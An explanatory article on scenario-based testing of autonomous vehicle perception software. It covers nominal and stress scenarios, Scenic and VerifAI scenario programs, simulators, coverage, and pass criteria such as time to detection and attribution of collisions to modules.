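# Scenario-based testing of autonomous vehicle perception: nominal scenarios, stress scenarios and what coverage results can show

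## What is tested, and why in simulated scenarios

An autonomous vehicle drives itself on the roads and in the weather its developer built it for. To do this, it relies on a perception system that constantly tracks which cars, cyclists and pedestrians are nearby, where they are and how they are moving. Most of the system's software consists of neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. Their mistakes are hard to foresee, and scenario-based testing is a common way to look for them. An engineer describes a short traffic situation, runs the vehicle's software through it, usually in a simulator, and checks the output. Some situations resemble everyday driving, while others are included because the system will probably get them wrong.

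### From sensor data to an object list

Autonomous vehicles typically carry at least cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Perception software merges the raw data into what *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) calls a world model. Its core is usually a list of objects, with one entry for each road user around the car. The software has to detect each object, classify it (pedestrian, cyclist, truck), estimate its position, size and velocity, and track it by recognising it as the same object from one moment to the next. Planning software uses the list to decide whether to steer or brake, so it cannot respond to a pedestrian who is missing from it.

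Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. The software may miss her, or it may report a pedestrian where there is none. Hoss and colleagues call both of these existence errors. It may detect her but estimate her speed at, say, half the true value (a state error), so that the planner predicts the car will pass before she reaches the lane. It may also label her a cyclist (a classification error), so that the planner predicts the wrong kind of movement. Tracking can also fail. If the software gives her a new identity each time the van hides her, it may have to estimate her speed from scratch.

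For most safety-critical car software, engineers can use a stronger method than testing. ISO 26262, the automotive standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, assumes a complete specification. Engineers break the safety requirements down in stages and verify each refinement against its specification. This method does not work for pedestrian recognition because nobody can write a complete specification for it. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) gives an example of a partial rule. If no pedestrian is taller than nine feet, a filter can reject any detection that is. But no list of conditions covers every person, including a child in a costume or a man carrying a door, and excludes everything else. Developers therefore supply examples, and a set of examples is necessarily incomplete.

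Inspectors cannot verify a trained network by reading it line by line. The program code only describes how to multiply and add, while the behaviour depends on a huge number of learned numerical weights, and no line of them defines a pedestrian. Successful training does not count as verification either. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) notes that a trained model is correct only with respect to its training set, and even then only within the limits of the model and the learning algorithm. The model may also have overfitted, which means it learned details that are incidental to those examples. Hoss and colleagues report that the literature therefore concludes that nobody can fully verify perception and that tests of it are in general incomplete.

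A second standard, ISO/PAS 21448, the forerunner of ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even when nothing in the vehicle has broken. It calls for developers to identify "triggering events", such as bad weather or poor reflections, that can set off hazardous behaviour. It does not specify how to carry out the perception tests, and Hoss and colleagues found the same gap in most of the other standards they reviewed.

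### Why mileage does not settle the matter

The obvious alternative is to drive the car a long way and count what goes wrong. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, worked out how far. Let R be the probability that the car gets through a mile without a failure. If it then drives n miles with no failure at all, the confidence C with which one can claim a reliability of at least R is

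C = 1 − Rⁿ, which gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so matching them means R = 0.9999999891. For 95% confidence, the formula gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Even this assumes that nobody dies during the driving. Showing that the cars' fatality rate is 20% lower than the human rate, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, would take the same fleet about 11 billion miles, or about 500 years.

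The argument has most force for deaths. Injuries and ordinary crashes are much more frequent, and for these Kalra and Paddock's failure-free distances shrink to 3.9 million and 1.6 million miles. Ten years later one company has driven far enough to show the difference. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi business, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. On its own analysis its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers on comparable surface streets. The research institute of the American car insurers has checked a smaller sample independently: IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction at 68%, for crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles. (In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for humans.)

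Road mileage is therefore enough to answer the question about injuries, at least for one operator in the cities where it already drives, but not yet the one about deaths. Waymo's figures combine fatal crashes with serious-injury crashes, and according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, a French press report of September 2026, the company does not yet have enough miles to separate them. At the human rate of 2013, 271 million miles would result in about three deaths, too few to estimate a rate with any precision.

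The miles also come too late to inform the decision to put a car on the road. Waymo describes its crash data as retrospective validation and says it judges readiness by other methods. Kalra and Paddock's formula also assumes that the chance of failure is the same on every mile. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* that a software update can break this assumption, though they still think it is a useful approximation.

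Crash counts are an especially poor measure of perception. If the software overlooks a pedestrian who stays on the pavement, the error will not appear in any crash record. If the car does hit someone, the fault may lie in planning rather than perception.

### Building the situation instead of waiting for it

In scenario-based testing, engineers set up a situation instead of waiting for it to occur. For example, they can place a pedestrian behind a van, on a proving ground or in a simulator, to see how the system copes. In a simulator nobody gets hurt, and engineers can repeat exactly the same scenario with the next software version or change only the light. But real sensors interact with rain, glass and wet asphalt in ways that are hard to reproduce, which is why Hoss and colleagues still regard real-world tests as pivotal. The difference between how a system behaves in simulation and on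 the road is called the reality gap.

Choosing scenarios starts with the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions, such as roads, weather, light and speeds, in which the developer intends the vehicle to drive itself. A developer might include city streets by day and night and exclude snow. The ODD does not specify how common each condition is. The operational profile is a probability distribution that gives the frequency of each scenario in real driving within the ODD. Rain at night, for example, may be inside the ODD but make up only a small part of the profile. The profile also changes over time, for instance with new roads and roadworks, and Zhao and colleagues leave open how to estimate it.

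A scenario usually means a sequence of scenes, each a snapshot of the surroundings and everyone in them. Engineers describe scenarios at four levels of detail.

| Level | What it contains | The pedestrian and the van |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The situation in ordinary language | A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van into the path of the car. |
| Abstract | The same situation in a form that a computer can read | Road: urban, two lanes. Van: stationary at the right-hand kerb. Pedestrian: starts behind the van, crosses the car's lane. |
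| Logical | Parameters, with a range for each | Pedestrian speed from 0.5 to 2 m/s, and further ranges for the car's speed, its distance from the pedestrian when she appears, and the light. |
| Concrete | One value for every parameter, so that the test can run | Pedestrian at 1.4 m/s, car at 30 km/h, distance 15 m, dusk. |

Most of the hard choices come between the last two rows. A logical scenario with continuous parameters contains infinitely many concrete ones. Even with only ten values for each of six parameters, there are a million combinations, and an ODD contains many logical scenarios. Every test suite is therefore a selection, and what its results mean depends on how its scenarios were chosen.

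### Open loop and closed loop

The same concrete scenario can be used in an open-loop or a closed-loop test. In an open-loop test, the sensor data are fixed in advance, either recorded by a real car or rendered by a simulator. The tester compares the perception software's object list with a reference that gives the true position of every road user in the scene. The software's output does not affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the object list goes to the planner, the simulated car brakes or fails to brake, and the next camera image depends on what the car did. The tester then scores the outcome, for example whether the car hit the pedestrian.

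If the software detects the pedestrian a few tenths of a second late, an open-loop test measures that delay exactly, and the developer can replay the same data to every later version. Finding out whether the delay mattered takes a closed-loop test, which gives an answer for one particular planner and set of brakes but mixes the performance of perception with that of everything downstream. If a cautious planner had already slowed down for the van, the car would stop in time and the poor detection would be recorded as a pass. Conversely, a ghost detection that makes the car brake hard in moving traffic may have little effect on an open-loop score. Hoss and colleagues concentrate on open-loop tests because these allow offline comparison of different perception algorithms on recorded data. A developer who has to argue that the vehicle is safe will also need some closed-loop evidence.

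### Nominal and stress scenarios

A nominal scenario represents ordinary driving. The term is ambiguous because engineers can assemble a suite of such scenarios in two ways. They can pick scenarios by hand, such as an adult crossing a dry road at a normal pace in daylight. Or they can sample scenarios from the operational profile, so that each kind of situation appears as often as it does in real driving. A sampled suite will therefore contain some rain, some darkness and the occasional running child.

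Only the sampled suite can be used to estimate the probability of failure per scenario (pfs), the chance that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from the profile. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in twenty encounters with pedestrians happens at night in the rain, that the system fails in a tenth of those, and that it never fails otherwise. Its true pfs is then one in 200. A thousand hand-picked scenarios in dry daylight would produce no failures, which could be mistaken for evidence that the system is nearly perfect. A thousand scenarios sampled from the profile would produce about five. The hand-picked suite is still useful, for instance as a quick check that an update has not broken something basic.

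Software engineers have distinguished debug testing from acceptance testing for decades. Zhao and colleagues describe debug testing as an attempt to find faults that typically ignores the operational profile, while acceptance testing assesses how good the product already is and depends on the profile.

A stress scenario is one that the tester chooses because it is likely to be hard for the system. It may be based on a known weakness, meaning a condition in which the network is already known to perform badly from data, past incidents or the physics of the sensors. Low sun behind the pedestrian is a plausible example, and the triggering events of ISO/PAS 21448 are another source. An algorithm can also find stress scenarios by adversarial search, which uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones, with the aim of making the system fail. Despite the name, this search involves no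 opponent, and its results count as stress scenarios when it keeps to conditions that traffic and weather produce by themselves. A person who sticks patterns on a road sign to fool the network poses a security problem, which requires different tests.

### Where it fails, and how often

Testing is meant to show where the system fails and how often it will fail on the road. Stress scenarios are suited to the first purpose because they help map the failure region, the set of parameter values at which the system fails (for example, fast pedestrians at dusk within a certain distance). Engineers can then retrain the network or narrow the ODD. But a 30% failure rate in stress scenarios does not mean that the system will fail in 30% of its encounters with pedestrians on the road, and that rate cannot be estimated from the stress result alone.

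Fixing the faults that stress tests find may also improve safety less than the number of fixes suggests. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems by E. Adams, in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", meaning that each would cause a failure, on average, once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing a hundred of these helps less than removing one fault that causes a failure every five years, provided each failure does the same harm. Failures in a car often differ in harm, and a rare one that kills someone can matter more than a common one that dents a bumper. Coverage is the share of a declared set of conditions or combinations that the tests have exercised. Zhao and colleagues stress that it can reach 100% and still leave the probability of a crash in the next random scenario unknown.

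## Building the scenario suite

A tester builds a suite from the top down, starting with the conditions in the ODD. The tester derives types of situation from these conditions, writes each type as a logical scenario, draws concrete scenarios from it and runs them in a simulator that produces sensor data. If the tester leaves a condition such as a dirty lens off the initial list, no sampling method will produce it later.

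### From the ODD to a list of situations

The ODD usually exists as a document, which the tester turns into a checklist of roads, junctions, speeds, light, weather and road users. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, has published a taxonomy that helps with this. In *ViSTA*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2021) built a suite for Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. They started by noting every crosswalk, junction, bus stop and parking area on the simulator's map. Their test categories also allow for conditions outside the ODD, where the vehicle should bring itself to a safe state instead of driving on.

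The situations come from experts, crash records, recorded driving and standards. Experts can target a known weakness and think of situations that no car has yet recorded. Piazzoni and colleagues favoured manual design because it gave them more diverse and complete scenarios, and they used automation for slight variations. But writing scenarios by hand is slow, and the result depends on who does it. Viswanadha, Indaheng and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing the IEEE AV Test Challenge with Scenic and VerifAI*, chose to vary the parameters that they observed seemed to produce interesting and diverse simulations. Someone watching the traffic in a simulation could easily overlook details such as the colour of a coat.

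Crash records show what has hurt people, but they mostly show where human drivers fail. A network may fail in other situations, for instance when a bus has a life-size photograph of a person on its side. Police reports also rarely include how reflective a jacket was or what stood behind the pedestrian. Such details seem to matter. In a paper on automatic emergency braking for pedestrians, Petersson notes that test performance falls as the traffic environment becomes more realistic, and that analyses of real crashes find only a limited safety effect.

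Recorded driving is the only one of these sources that can show how often each situation occurs, so an operational profile has to draw on it. It also preserves combinations that occur together, such as rain and umbrellas. But Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Scenic* that collecting and labelling road data is slow and expensive, and may be impossible for rare, dangerous events such as crashes. If the fleet's own perception software labels the recordings, the scenario database will also be biased, because it will omit any pedestrian the software overlooked on the road.

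Standards provide a baseline that a regulator will recognise, though usually a limited one. According to Hoss and colleagues, the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping describes a minimum set of scenarios in words, including pedestrians and motorcyclists near the edge of the required field of view, and the inspecting body chooses the actual values. UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, calls for at least the rates of missed and falsely detected objects. Viswanadha and colleagues took their ten scenarios from an NHTSA report, and only two of them include a pedestrian.

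Ready-made scenario libraries also exist. *Traffic Scenarios*, a catalogue for a public competition on the open-source simulator CARLA, includes a pedestrian emerging from behind a parked vehicle. *Crossing person*, from the documentation of the vendor Foretellix, describes a crossing pedestrian by start position, side of the road, duration and speed. A simulator can use these values to calculate the pedestrian's position at every moment, but they do not determine whether a camera can detect her.

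### What the sensors receive

The checklist therefore needs a second part for conditions that change the sensor data but not the traffic. Low light makes camera images noisy, but lidar works in the dark because it supplies its own light. Rain and fog scatter laser pulses, which shortens the lidar's range and can add false points. Dark fabric reflects little of the pulse and may blend into a wet road in camera images. Poles and posters clutter the background, and dirt on the lens blurs the same patch of every image.

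Partial occlusion is a good example because it is common. Fremont and colleagues tested a car-detection network trained on images captured by driving at random around the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The network did much worse when one car partly hid another. Raising the share of such images in the training set, without changing its size, greatly improved performance on them and did not harm performance on ordinary images.

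For a scenario in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, a tester might choose the six parameters below. The choice of parameters and all the numbers are illustrative.

| Parameter | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Day, dusk, lit night, unlit night | 4 |
| Weather | Dry, rain, fog | 3 |
| Occlusion of the pedestrian | 0–25%, 25–50%, 50–75% | 3 |
| Contrast between clothing and background | High, medium, low | 3 |
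| Posture and size | Adult, child, crouching person | 3 |
| Distance at first visibility | 10–20 m, 20–30 m, 30–40 m, 40–50 m | 4 |

Multiplying the numbers of levels gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 1,296 combinations, or cells. Most cells contain many concrete scenarios, since a distance of 20–30 m can mean 21 m or 29 m.

Occlusion here means the share of the pedestrian's body that the van hides, averaged over the first second in which any part of her is in view. First visibility is the moment when a straight line from the sensor first reaches her without meeting a solid object, regardless of fog or darkness. If fog counted as an obstacle and limited sight to 30 m, the 216 cells that combine fog with a distance above 30 m would be contradictory. Under this definition, they are valid tests of whether the sensors can detect her through the fog.

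The grid leaves out dirt, clutter and the speeds of the car and the pedestrian, which the tester must hold constant or vary separately. It also doesn't yet show whether the ranges have the right limits.

### A scenario as a program

Scenic is a programming language for describing scenarios, developed at the University of California. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes and the behaviour of the road users in them, and each sample is a concrete scenario. The simplified program below describes the van scene. It omits the set-up, which loads the map, permits a pedestrian on the carriageway and defines the behaviour `StepOut`.

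```
1  ego = new Car
2  spot = new OrientedPoint on visible curb
3  van = new Truck left of spot by Range(0.2, 0.5)
4  ped = new Pedestrian ahead of van by Range(0.3, 1.0),
5      with behavior StepOut(Range(0.5, 2.0))
6  param weather = Uniform('ClearNoon', 'HardRainNoon', 'ClearSunset')
7  require (not ego can see ped) until (distance to ped) < 40
```

Line 1 creates the car under test, which Scenic users call the ego. The line gives no position, so by default Scenic places the car at a random point on the road, facing in the direction of traffic. Line 2 picks a random point on the part of the kerb visible from the car. An `OrientedPoint` has a direction as well as a position, so line 3 can use "left of". Line 3 parks the van 20 to 50 cm from the kerb. `Range` makes every value in the interval equally likely, and Scenic uses the van's width to calculate where its centre must be.

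Line 4 puts the pedestrian just in front of the van, which hides her from a car approaching from behind. Line 5 gives her a behaviour, Scenic's term for what an object does over time (*Dynamic Scenarios*, Scenic documentation). She waits until the car is near and then walks across at 0.5 to 2 m/s. Line 6 sets the weather to one of three CARLA presets, each equally likely.

Line 7 is a constraint that makes Scenic discard any simulation in which the pedestrian comes into view while the car is 40 m or more away. Its form comes from *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2023), which used it for a car that emerges from behind buildings. To get the 30–40 m band of the grid, the tester adds a second requirement that, at some moment, the pedestrian is in view and more than 30 m from the car.

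A full program must also specify when a run ends. In a tutorial for CARLA, the run stops once the ego vehicle has slowed to below 0.1 m/s within 30 m of an obstacle.

Visibility constraints depend on correctly calculating which objects block the sensor's view of others. Scenic 2 checked only whether the corners of an object's bounding box lay inside the viewing cone, and it ignored anything in between. It would have labelled the pedestrian as visible while she stood behind the van, and the perception software would have been marked as missing her even though the sensor could not see her. Users filtered out such wrongly labelled images by hand. Vin and colleagues replaced the check with ray tracing, which follows lines of sight from the sensor and accounts for objects that block them.

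A tester can also start with a single known failure and use Scenic's `mutate` command to add random noise to the positions and directions of objects in that scene, which produces near-copies of it. Scenario programs can be useful outside the simulator too. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021) uses them to search labelled data for scenes that match a description, so a tester could check whether an invented scene appears in real recordings.

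### How VerifAI draws the tests

VerifAI, a toolkit from the same research group, runs Scenic programs as tests in the sequence Viswanadha and colleagues describe. It first compiles the program and extracts its feature space, which has one dimension for each quantity that may vary. A sampler then picks a point in this space, and the simulator sets up the corresponding scene. At every time step, the simulator returns the true state of the world, and the program selects each road user's next action. When the run ends, a monitor computes the safety measures and VerifAI stores the result in a table.

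Passive samplers ignore that table. The simplest draws points at random, while a Halton sampler follows a fixed number sequence that spreads them evenly through the space. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) also describes active samplers, which use the table to carry out adversarial search.

Viswanadha and colleagues ran each scenario for 30 minutes per sampler and obtained between 51 and 76 simulations. At that rate, one run for each of the 1,296 cells would take roughly 11 hours. They also checked in every run that the ego vehicle had moved at least 11 m, because the connection between Apollo and the simulator sometimes failed. Without this check, some runs in which the car never set off, and so hit nobody, could have been counted as safe driving.

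### Generating situations from a model

With Scenic, a person still has to think of each situation to test. VIVAS, a framework that began in a European Space Agency project, derives the situations from a model instead. *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework* (Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, 2025) applies it to highway driving.

Goyal and colleagues' symbolic model is a set of logical and arithmetic rules for three cars on three lanes, in one-second steps. The ego car stays in the middle lane, and the other two move freely within limits on speed and acceleration. Eight cells, such as "ahead in the left lane", surround the ego car. An abstract scenario specifies which cells the other two cars occupy at one moment and at a later one, so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 possible scenarios. They selected 144, partly by dropping mirror images.

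To generate a scenario, VIVAS passes the claim that the scenario can never occur to a model checker, a program that searches the rules for a counterexample. Any counterexample is a step-by-step sequence of speeds and lane changes that produces the scenario. VIVAS then translates the sequence into commands for CARLA. With four weather settings and three starting positions, the 144 abstract scenarios became 1,728 runs for each driving system tested.

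Many of these runs did not reproduce the intended manoeuvres. With Interfuser, the driving system that did best on this measure, 816 of the 1,728 runs did, and 90 of the 144 situations occurred at least once. With another system, LAV, only 35 situations occurred. In the model, the ego cruised at constant speed, but in CARLA its speed varied by up to 1 m/s, and some cars accelerated at 12 m/s² when the model's limit was 5.6. VIVAS checks each run afterwards and excludes those that missed their situation from the coverage count. Interfuser crashed in 253 runs, of which 81 matched the intended scenario.

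The method covers traffic thoroughly but perception less so, because in its model the ego vehicle perceives its surroundings perfectly. VIVAS adds weather only when it turns an abstract scenario into runs, using settings that Goyal and colleagues chose for their effect on cameras, such as low sun ahead with reflections in puddles. One combination of manoeuvres led to a crash in night rain but in none of the other three settings. Over the whole suite, however, Interfuser crashed slightly more often at clear noon, the setting meant as ideal, than in night rain (69 runs against 62), so a tester's intuition about which weather is hard needs checking against results.

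Time is also a practical limit. Each run took 5 to 10 minutes on the computer used, so running each of the 1,296 cells once would take 4.5 to 9 days.

### What different simulators can vary

CARLA is built on a game engine. Artists model streets, vehicles and people, and the software computes sensor data from these models. Testers can change any setting the simulator exposes and score results against the exact position of every object. But a setting may not affect every sensor. In CARLA as Goyal and colleagues used it, the weather affected only the colour cameras, not the lidar or how the cars moved. For a lidar detector, the dry, rain and fog versions of a cell would therefore be the same test, and the 1,296 cells would provide at most 432 different tests.

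Simulation from recorded drives starts with the camera and lidar data of a real trip. Software fits a three-dimensional model to the data and renders the street again from the slightly different path that a new version of the driving software would take. The textures and clutter come from a real place, which makes this approach attractive for testing perception, but testers have less control over the scene. Shadows and wet reflections are part of the recorded colours, so turning a dry noon into a rainy night requires another model to relight the scene. Images also tend to get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path, and if the tester removes a van, the software has to fill in what was hidden behind it.

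A learned world model is a neural network that generates sensor data, often from a text prompt. In principle it can depict anything, including a crouching child in fog, but it may not produce what the prompt requests. In *WM-Cov*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) separately count the conditions a tester requested, the conditions that occurred, and those supported by valid evidence. They ran DriveArena, in which one program moves the traffic, a network called WorldDreamer generates the images and the driving software responds. From 360 requests, with prompts such as rain and occlusion at night, they obtained 304 complete runs and 56 partial ones. The completion rate was 174 out of 180 for 5-second runs and 130 out of 180 for 7.5-second runs.

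Even a complete run shows only that the chain of programs worked to the end. Cui and colleagues do not present it as evidence of visual realism, and they warn that a request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night could produce a daytime scene with only vehicles. Faults in the simulation can also look like failures of the car. They classified 690 of a separate set of 1,219 dangerous-looking events from a traffic simulator as artefacts. They exclude events such as an emergency stop caused by a gap in the digital map.

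A game engine is the sensible starting point for the van scene because the tester needs to set each of the six parameters exactly. The tester can then use reconstructed drives to check whether the results hold against real backgrounds. World models are more useful as a source of scenes that nobody has listed, as long as someone checks every image before it counts as a test.

### Common faults in a suite

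Sampling parameters independently is an easy mistake to make, because a program does this by default when each parameter is drawn on its own line of code. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20% of encounters with pedestrians happen in rain and 30% involve low-contrast clothing. Independent sampling combines the two in 6% of the tests. If half of all pedestrians wear low-contrast clothing when it rains, the true share is 10%, and a suite meant to follow the operational profile contains too few of these hard cases. Sampling such parameters jointly, for instance by drawing whole combinations from recorded data, corrects this.

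A similar mistake can occur within a single weather setting. Goyal and colleagues list a night-rain setting with rain and puddles at their maximum of 100 but wetness at 0.

Sampling can also produce impossible scenes. Fremont and colleagues note that if a program placed 12 cars completely at random, some would face sideways and others would overlap. Scenic rejects overlapping objects automatically, but a tester has to write the less obvious rules by hand. Viswanadha and colleagues add that it is usually hard to calculate in advance which part of the feature space leads to valid simulations.

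Rejecting runs can also skew the distribution of walking speeds. If the pedestrian sets off when the car is 45 m away, a fast walker may come into view before the car is within 40 m, and line 7 of the program then discards the run. The remaining tests therefore contain a larger share of slow walkers than `Range(0.5, 2.0)` alone would produce. A histogram of the accepted speeds will show the shift.

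For perception testing, the most serious fault in a scenario suite is varying the traffic but leaving out the sensor data. Piazzoni and colleagues note that the modular test mode of SVL, the simulator they used, gives the driving software the true positions of all objects. Testing a thousand pedestrians in this mode would exercise the planner but not detection. Before running the full suite, the tester can change one parameter at a time and compare the raw camera images and lidar points. If they stay the same, the parameter is not affecting the sensor data.

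## Deciding what counts as a perception failure

The tester needs a rule, called a pass criterion, to decide whether a run counts as a failure. Suppose the perception software detects the pedestrian half a second after she comes into view from behind the van, and the car stops two metres short of her. The run passes if the rule only forbids collisions, but it produces about ten failures at 20 frames per second if the rule requires a detection in every frame. A failure count therefore means little unless the tester also states the rule.

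### Scores for single frames

The most common scores come from computer vision contests. For each frame, such as one camera image or one lidar rotation, a program pairs the boxes the software drew around objects with the true boxes. Recall is the share of real objects the software found. Precision is the share of its detections that match a real object. Lowering the confidence required to report an object raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision combines the two as the area under the curve of precision against recall.

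All these numbers depend on what counts as a match. One common measure is the area shared by the software's box and the true box, divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the software places a car and a pedestrian half a metre too far to the left. If the car is 1.8 m wide, the boxes share 1.3 m of a total 2.3 m, an overlap of 57%. If the pedestrian's box is half a metre wide, the overlap is zero. With a threshold of 50%, the software is counted as finding the car and missing the pedestrian, although it made the same error with both.

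*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, avoids this by measuring the distance between the centres of the boxes on the ground. Average precision, averaged over distance thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m, makes up half of its detection score. The other half covers errors in the position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes (such as sitting or standing) of the matched objects. But at a threshold of 4 m, a box on the pavement can count as a correct detection of a pedestrian in the lane. As Hoss and colleagues point out, any fixed threshold also blurs the distinction between existence errors and state errors. At a 2 m threshold, a displacement of 1.9 m counts as a position error, while one of 2.1 m counts as a missed pedestrian plus a false detection.

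Frame scores also don't show when the misses happen. Suppose the pedestrian is in view for four seconds, or 80 frames, and the software misses her in eight of them, for a recall of 90%. If the eight frames are scattered, tracking will probably fill the gaps. If they are the first eight, a car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 m before the software detects her.

### How early the software must detect her

The stopping distance gives a requirement that depends on time. A car at speed v, with a delay t before the brakes take effect and a deceleration a, needs

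d = v·t + v²/(2a).

For example, at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a delay of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car travels 6.9 m during the delay and 16.1 m while braking, about 23 m in total. The software must therefore detect the pedestrian by the time she is 23 m away. If she first becomes visible at a greater distance of D metres, the software has (D − 23)/13.9 seconds to detect her.

| Distance at first visibility | Time left for detection at 50 km/h |
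|---|---|
| 10–20 m | None |
| 20–30 m | None below 23 m, rising to 0.5 s at 30 m |
| 30–40 m | 0.5 to 1.2 s |
| 40–50 m | 1.2 to 1.9 s |

The requirement changes with the road and the speed. On a wet road that limits braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 31 m. At 30 km/h on a dry road, it needs only 10 m.

### Collisions that perfect perception could not prevent

The 10–20 m band contains 324 of the 1,296 cells in the grid for the van scene. At 50 km/h, the car cannot stop in time in any of them, even if the software detects the pedestrian in the first frame, so it will hit her unless she gets clear or the car can steer around her. A tester who counts every collision as a perception failure would blame perception for collisions that even perfect perception could not have prevented.

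A vehicle can fail a test that it could not have passed within its normal capabilities. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) call this false rejection in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. They cite a manual analysis of 192 simulated accidents generated by the test tool AV-Fuzzer. The analysis attributed 151 of them to the other vehicles. To prevent false rejection, they check before the test whether the car can brake from its initial speed within the space available.

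The unavoidable cases are still worth keeping in the suite, because early detection reduces the harm. If the pedestrian appears at 15 m, the car hits her at about 35 km/h when the software detects her at once and at about 44 km/h when detection takes 0.3 s. Both runs get the same result under a collision rule, but a limit on the time to detection, say 0.2 s after first visibility, would pass the first and fail the second. The tester has to base this limit on what the sensors can achieve, because the car couldn't stop in time however short the limit was.

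There may still be a planning fault. Perhaps the car should not have passed a parked van at 50 km/h when someone could step out from behind it. A perception criterion should not count that fault.

### Rules for a whole run

A time limit needs an exact definition. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019), in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, write such rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. Their detection rule has the form

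always [ (visible and not detected) → within t₁: (detected or no longer visible) ].

Whenever an object is visible but undetected, the sensor must detect it within t₁ seconds unless the object disappears from view first. A computer can check this after every run.

If t₁ is 0.5 s, software running at 20 frames per second passes this rule even if it detects the pedestrian in only one frame out of every ten. Those detections may never reach the planner, because many systems ignore objects that appear only briefly. In a CARLA experiment in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023), the planner received only objects that the software had tracked for four consecutive frames. At 20 frames per second, the fourth frame comes 0.15 s after the first, and a car at 50 km/h covers another 2 m in that time. The clock should therefore stop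 at the first stable detection, when the pedestrian enters the list of objects sent to the planner and stays on it. To avoid counting this confirmation time twice, the tester must also decide whether the 0.5 s delay in the stopping distance already includes it.

Software that reports pedestrians everywhere would score well if time to detection were the only measure. Tuncali and colleagues' other rules help with this problem. One limits how long the error in an object's position may stay large. Another forbids the car from using more than half its braking force for longer than a set time when a simple forecast predicts no collision. This rule would catch false detections that make the car brake.

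### What a collision or a near miss can show

The simplest closed-loop criterion is whether the car hit anything. Time to collision, the time left before impact if nobody changes speed or direction, also registers near misses. But like a collision rule, it can count a run as a perception failure when perception was not at fault. If the minimum allowed time to collision is 2 s, a car travelling at 50 km/h fails as soon as a pedestrian steps into its path less than 28 m ahead, before the software has had time to react.

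A pass can also be misleading. Suppose the pedestrian comes into view when the car is 40 m away, and she is 2 m from the car's path and walking towards it at 0.5 m/s. She needs 4 seconds to reach the path, but the car passes in 2.9 seconds, so it would miss her even with its cameras switched off. Li and colleagues call this false acceptance and recommend scenarios in which the vehicle fails unless it changes its speed. A tester can check for it by removing the pedestrian from the object list and running the scenario again. If the car still does not hit her, the original pass is no evidence about perception.

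Not every perception error leads to a failure of the vehicle. In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) took 100 uneventful scenarios, randomly enlarged, shrank or shifted the boxes that perception passed on, and repeated the experiment three times. Between 1% and 7% of the scenarios ended in a system failure with changes of up to 10%, and between 9% and 29% did with changes of up to 50%. This noise did not remove any boxes, so the experiment shows little about what happens when perception misses a pedestrian altogether.

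### Finding the module that caused the collision

A collision can happen even when perception has worked correctly. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) cites findings that failures often concentrate in the planning module. Tuncali and colleagues flag runs in which a sensor fails to locate a visible object accurately and a collision soon follows, but they note that this suggests a correlation and does not prove that the sensor error caused the collision.

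Wang and colleagues' tool, MoDitector, uses a stricter rule. It attributes a collision to a module only if that module alone made an error in the last 0.5 s before impact. Wang and colleagues applied it to Pylot, an open-source driving system, in CARLA. The tool varies the weather and the movements of other road users, and favours changes that increase the target module's errors relative to those of the others. It measures each module's errors relative to the input that module received. For instance, it shifts a vehicle's true path by perception's position error before comparing it with the predicted path, so that perception's error is not counted as a prediction error.

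The table gives totals over four highway and junction scenarios. Each total is an average of three repetitions, with a limit of three hours per run.

| Module | What counts as an error | Collisions attributed to this module alone | Best result of three other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Poor overlap between detected and true boxes, with more weight on near objects | 55.3 | 18.3 |
| Prediction | Predicted path far from the shifted true path | 75.3 | 25.3 |
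| Planning | Planned path runs into the predicted position of a detected object | 71.7 | 34.3 |
| Control | Car departs from the planned position or speed | 14.3 | 7.0 |

Wang and colleagues checked the tool's attributions by correcting the output of the module it had identified and rerunning the collisions. Replacing perception's boxes with the true ones prevented 89.2% of the collisions attributed to perception, and correcting prediction's output prevented 89.3% of those attributed to prediction. The figure for planning and control was 100%, but there the "correct" output was immediate braking. Braking would prevent many collisions whatever their cause, so this result is weak evidence that the tool had identified the right module.

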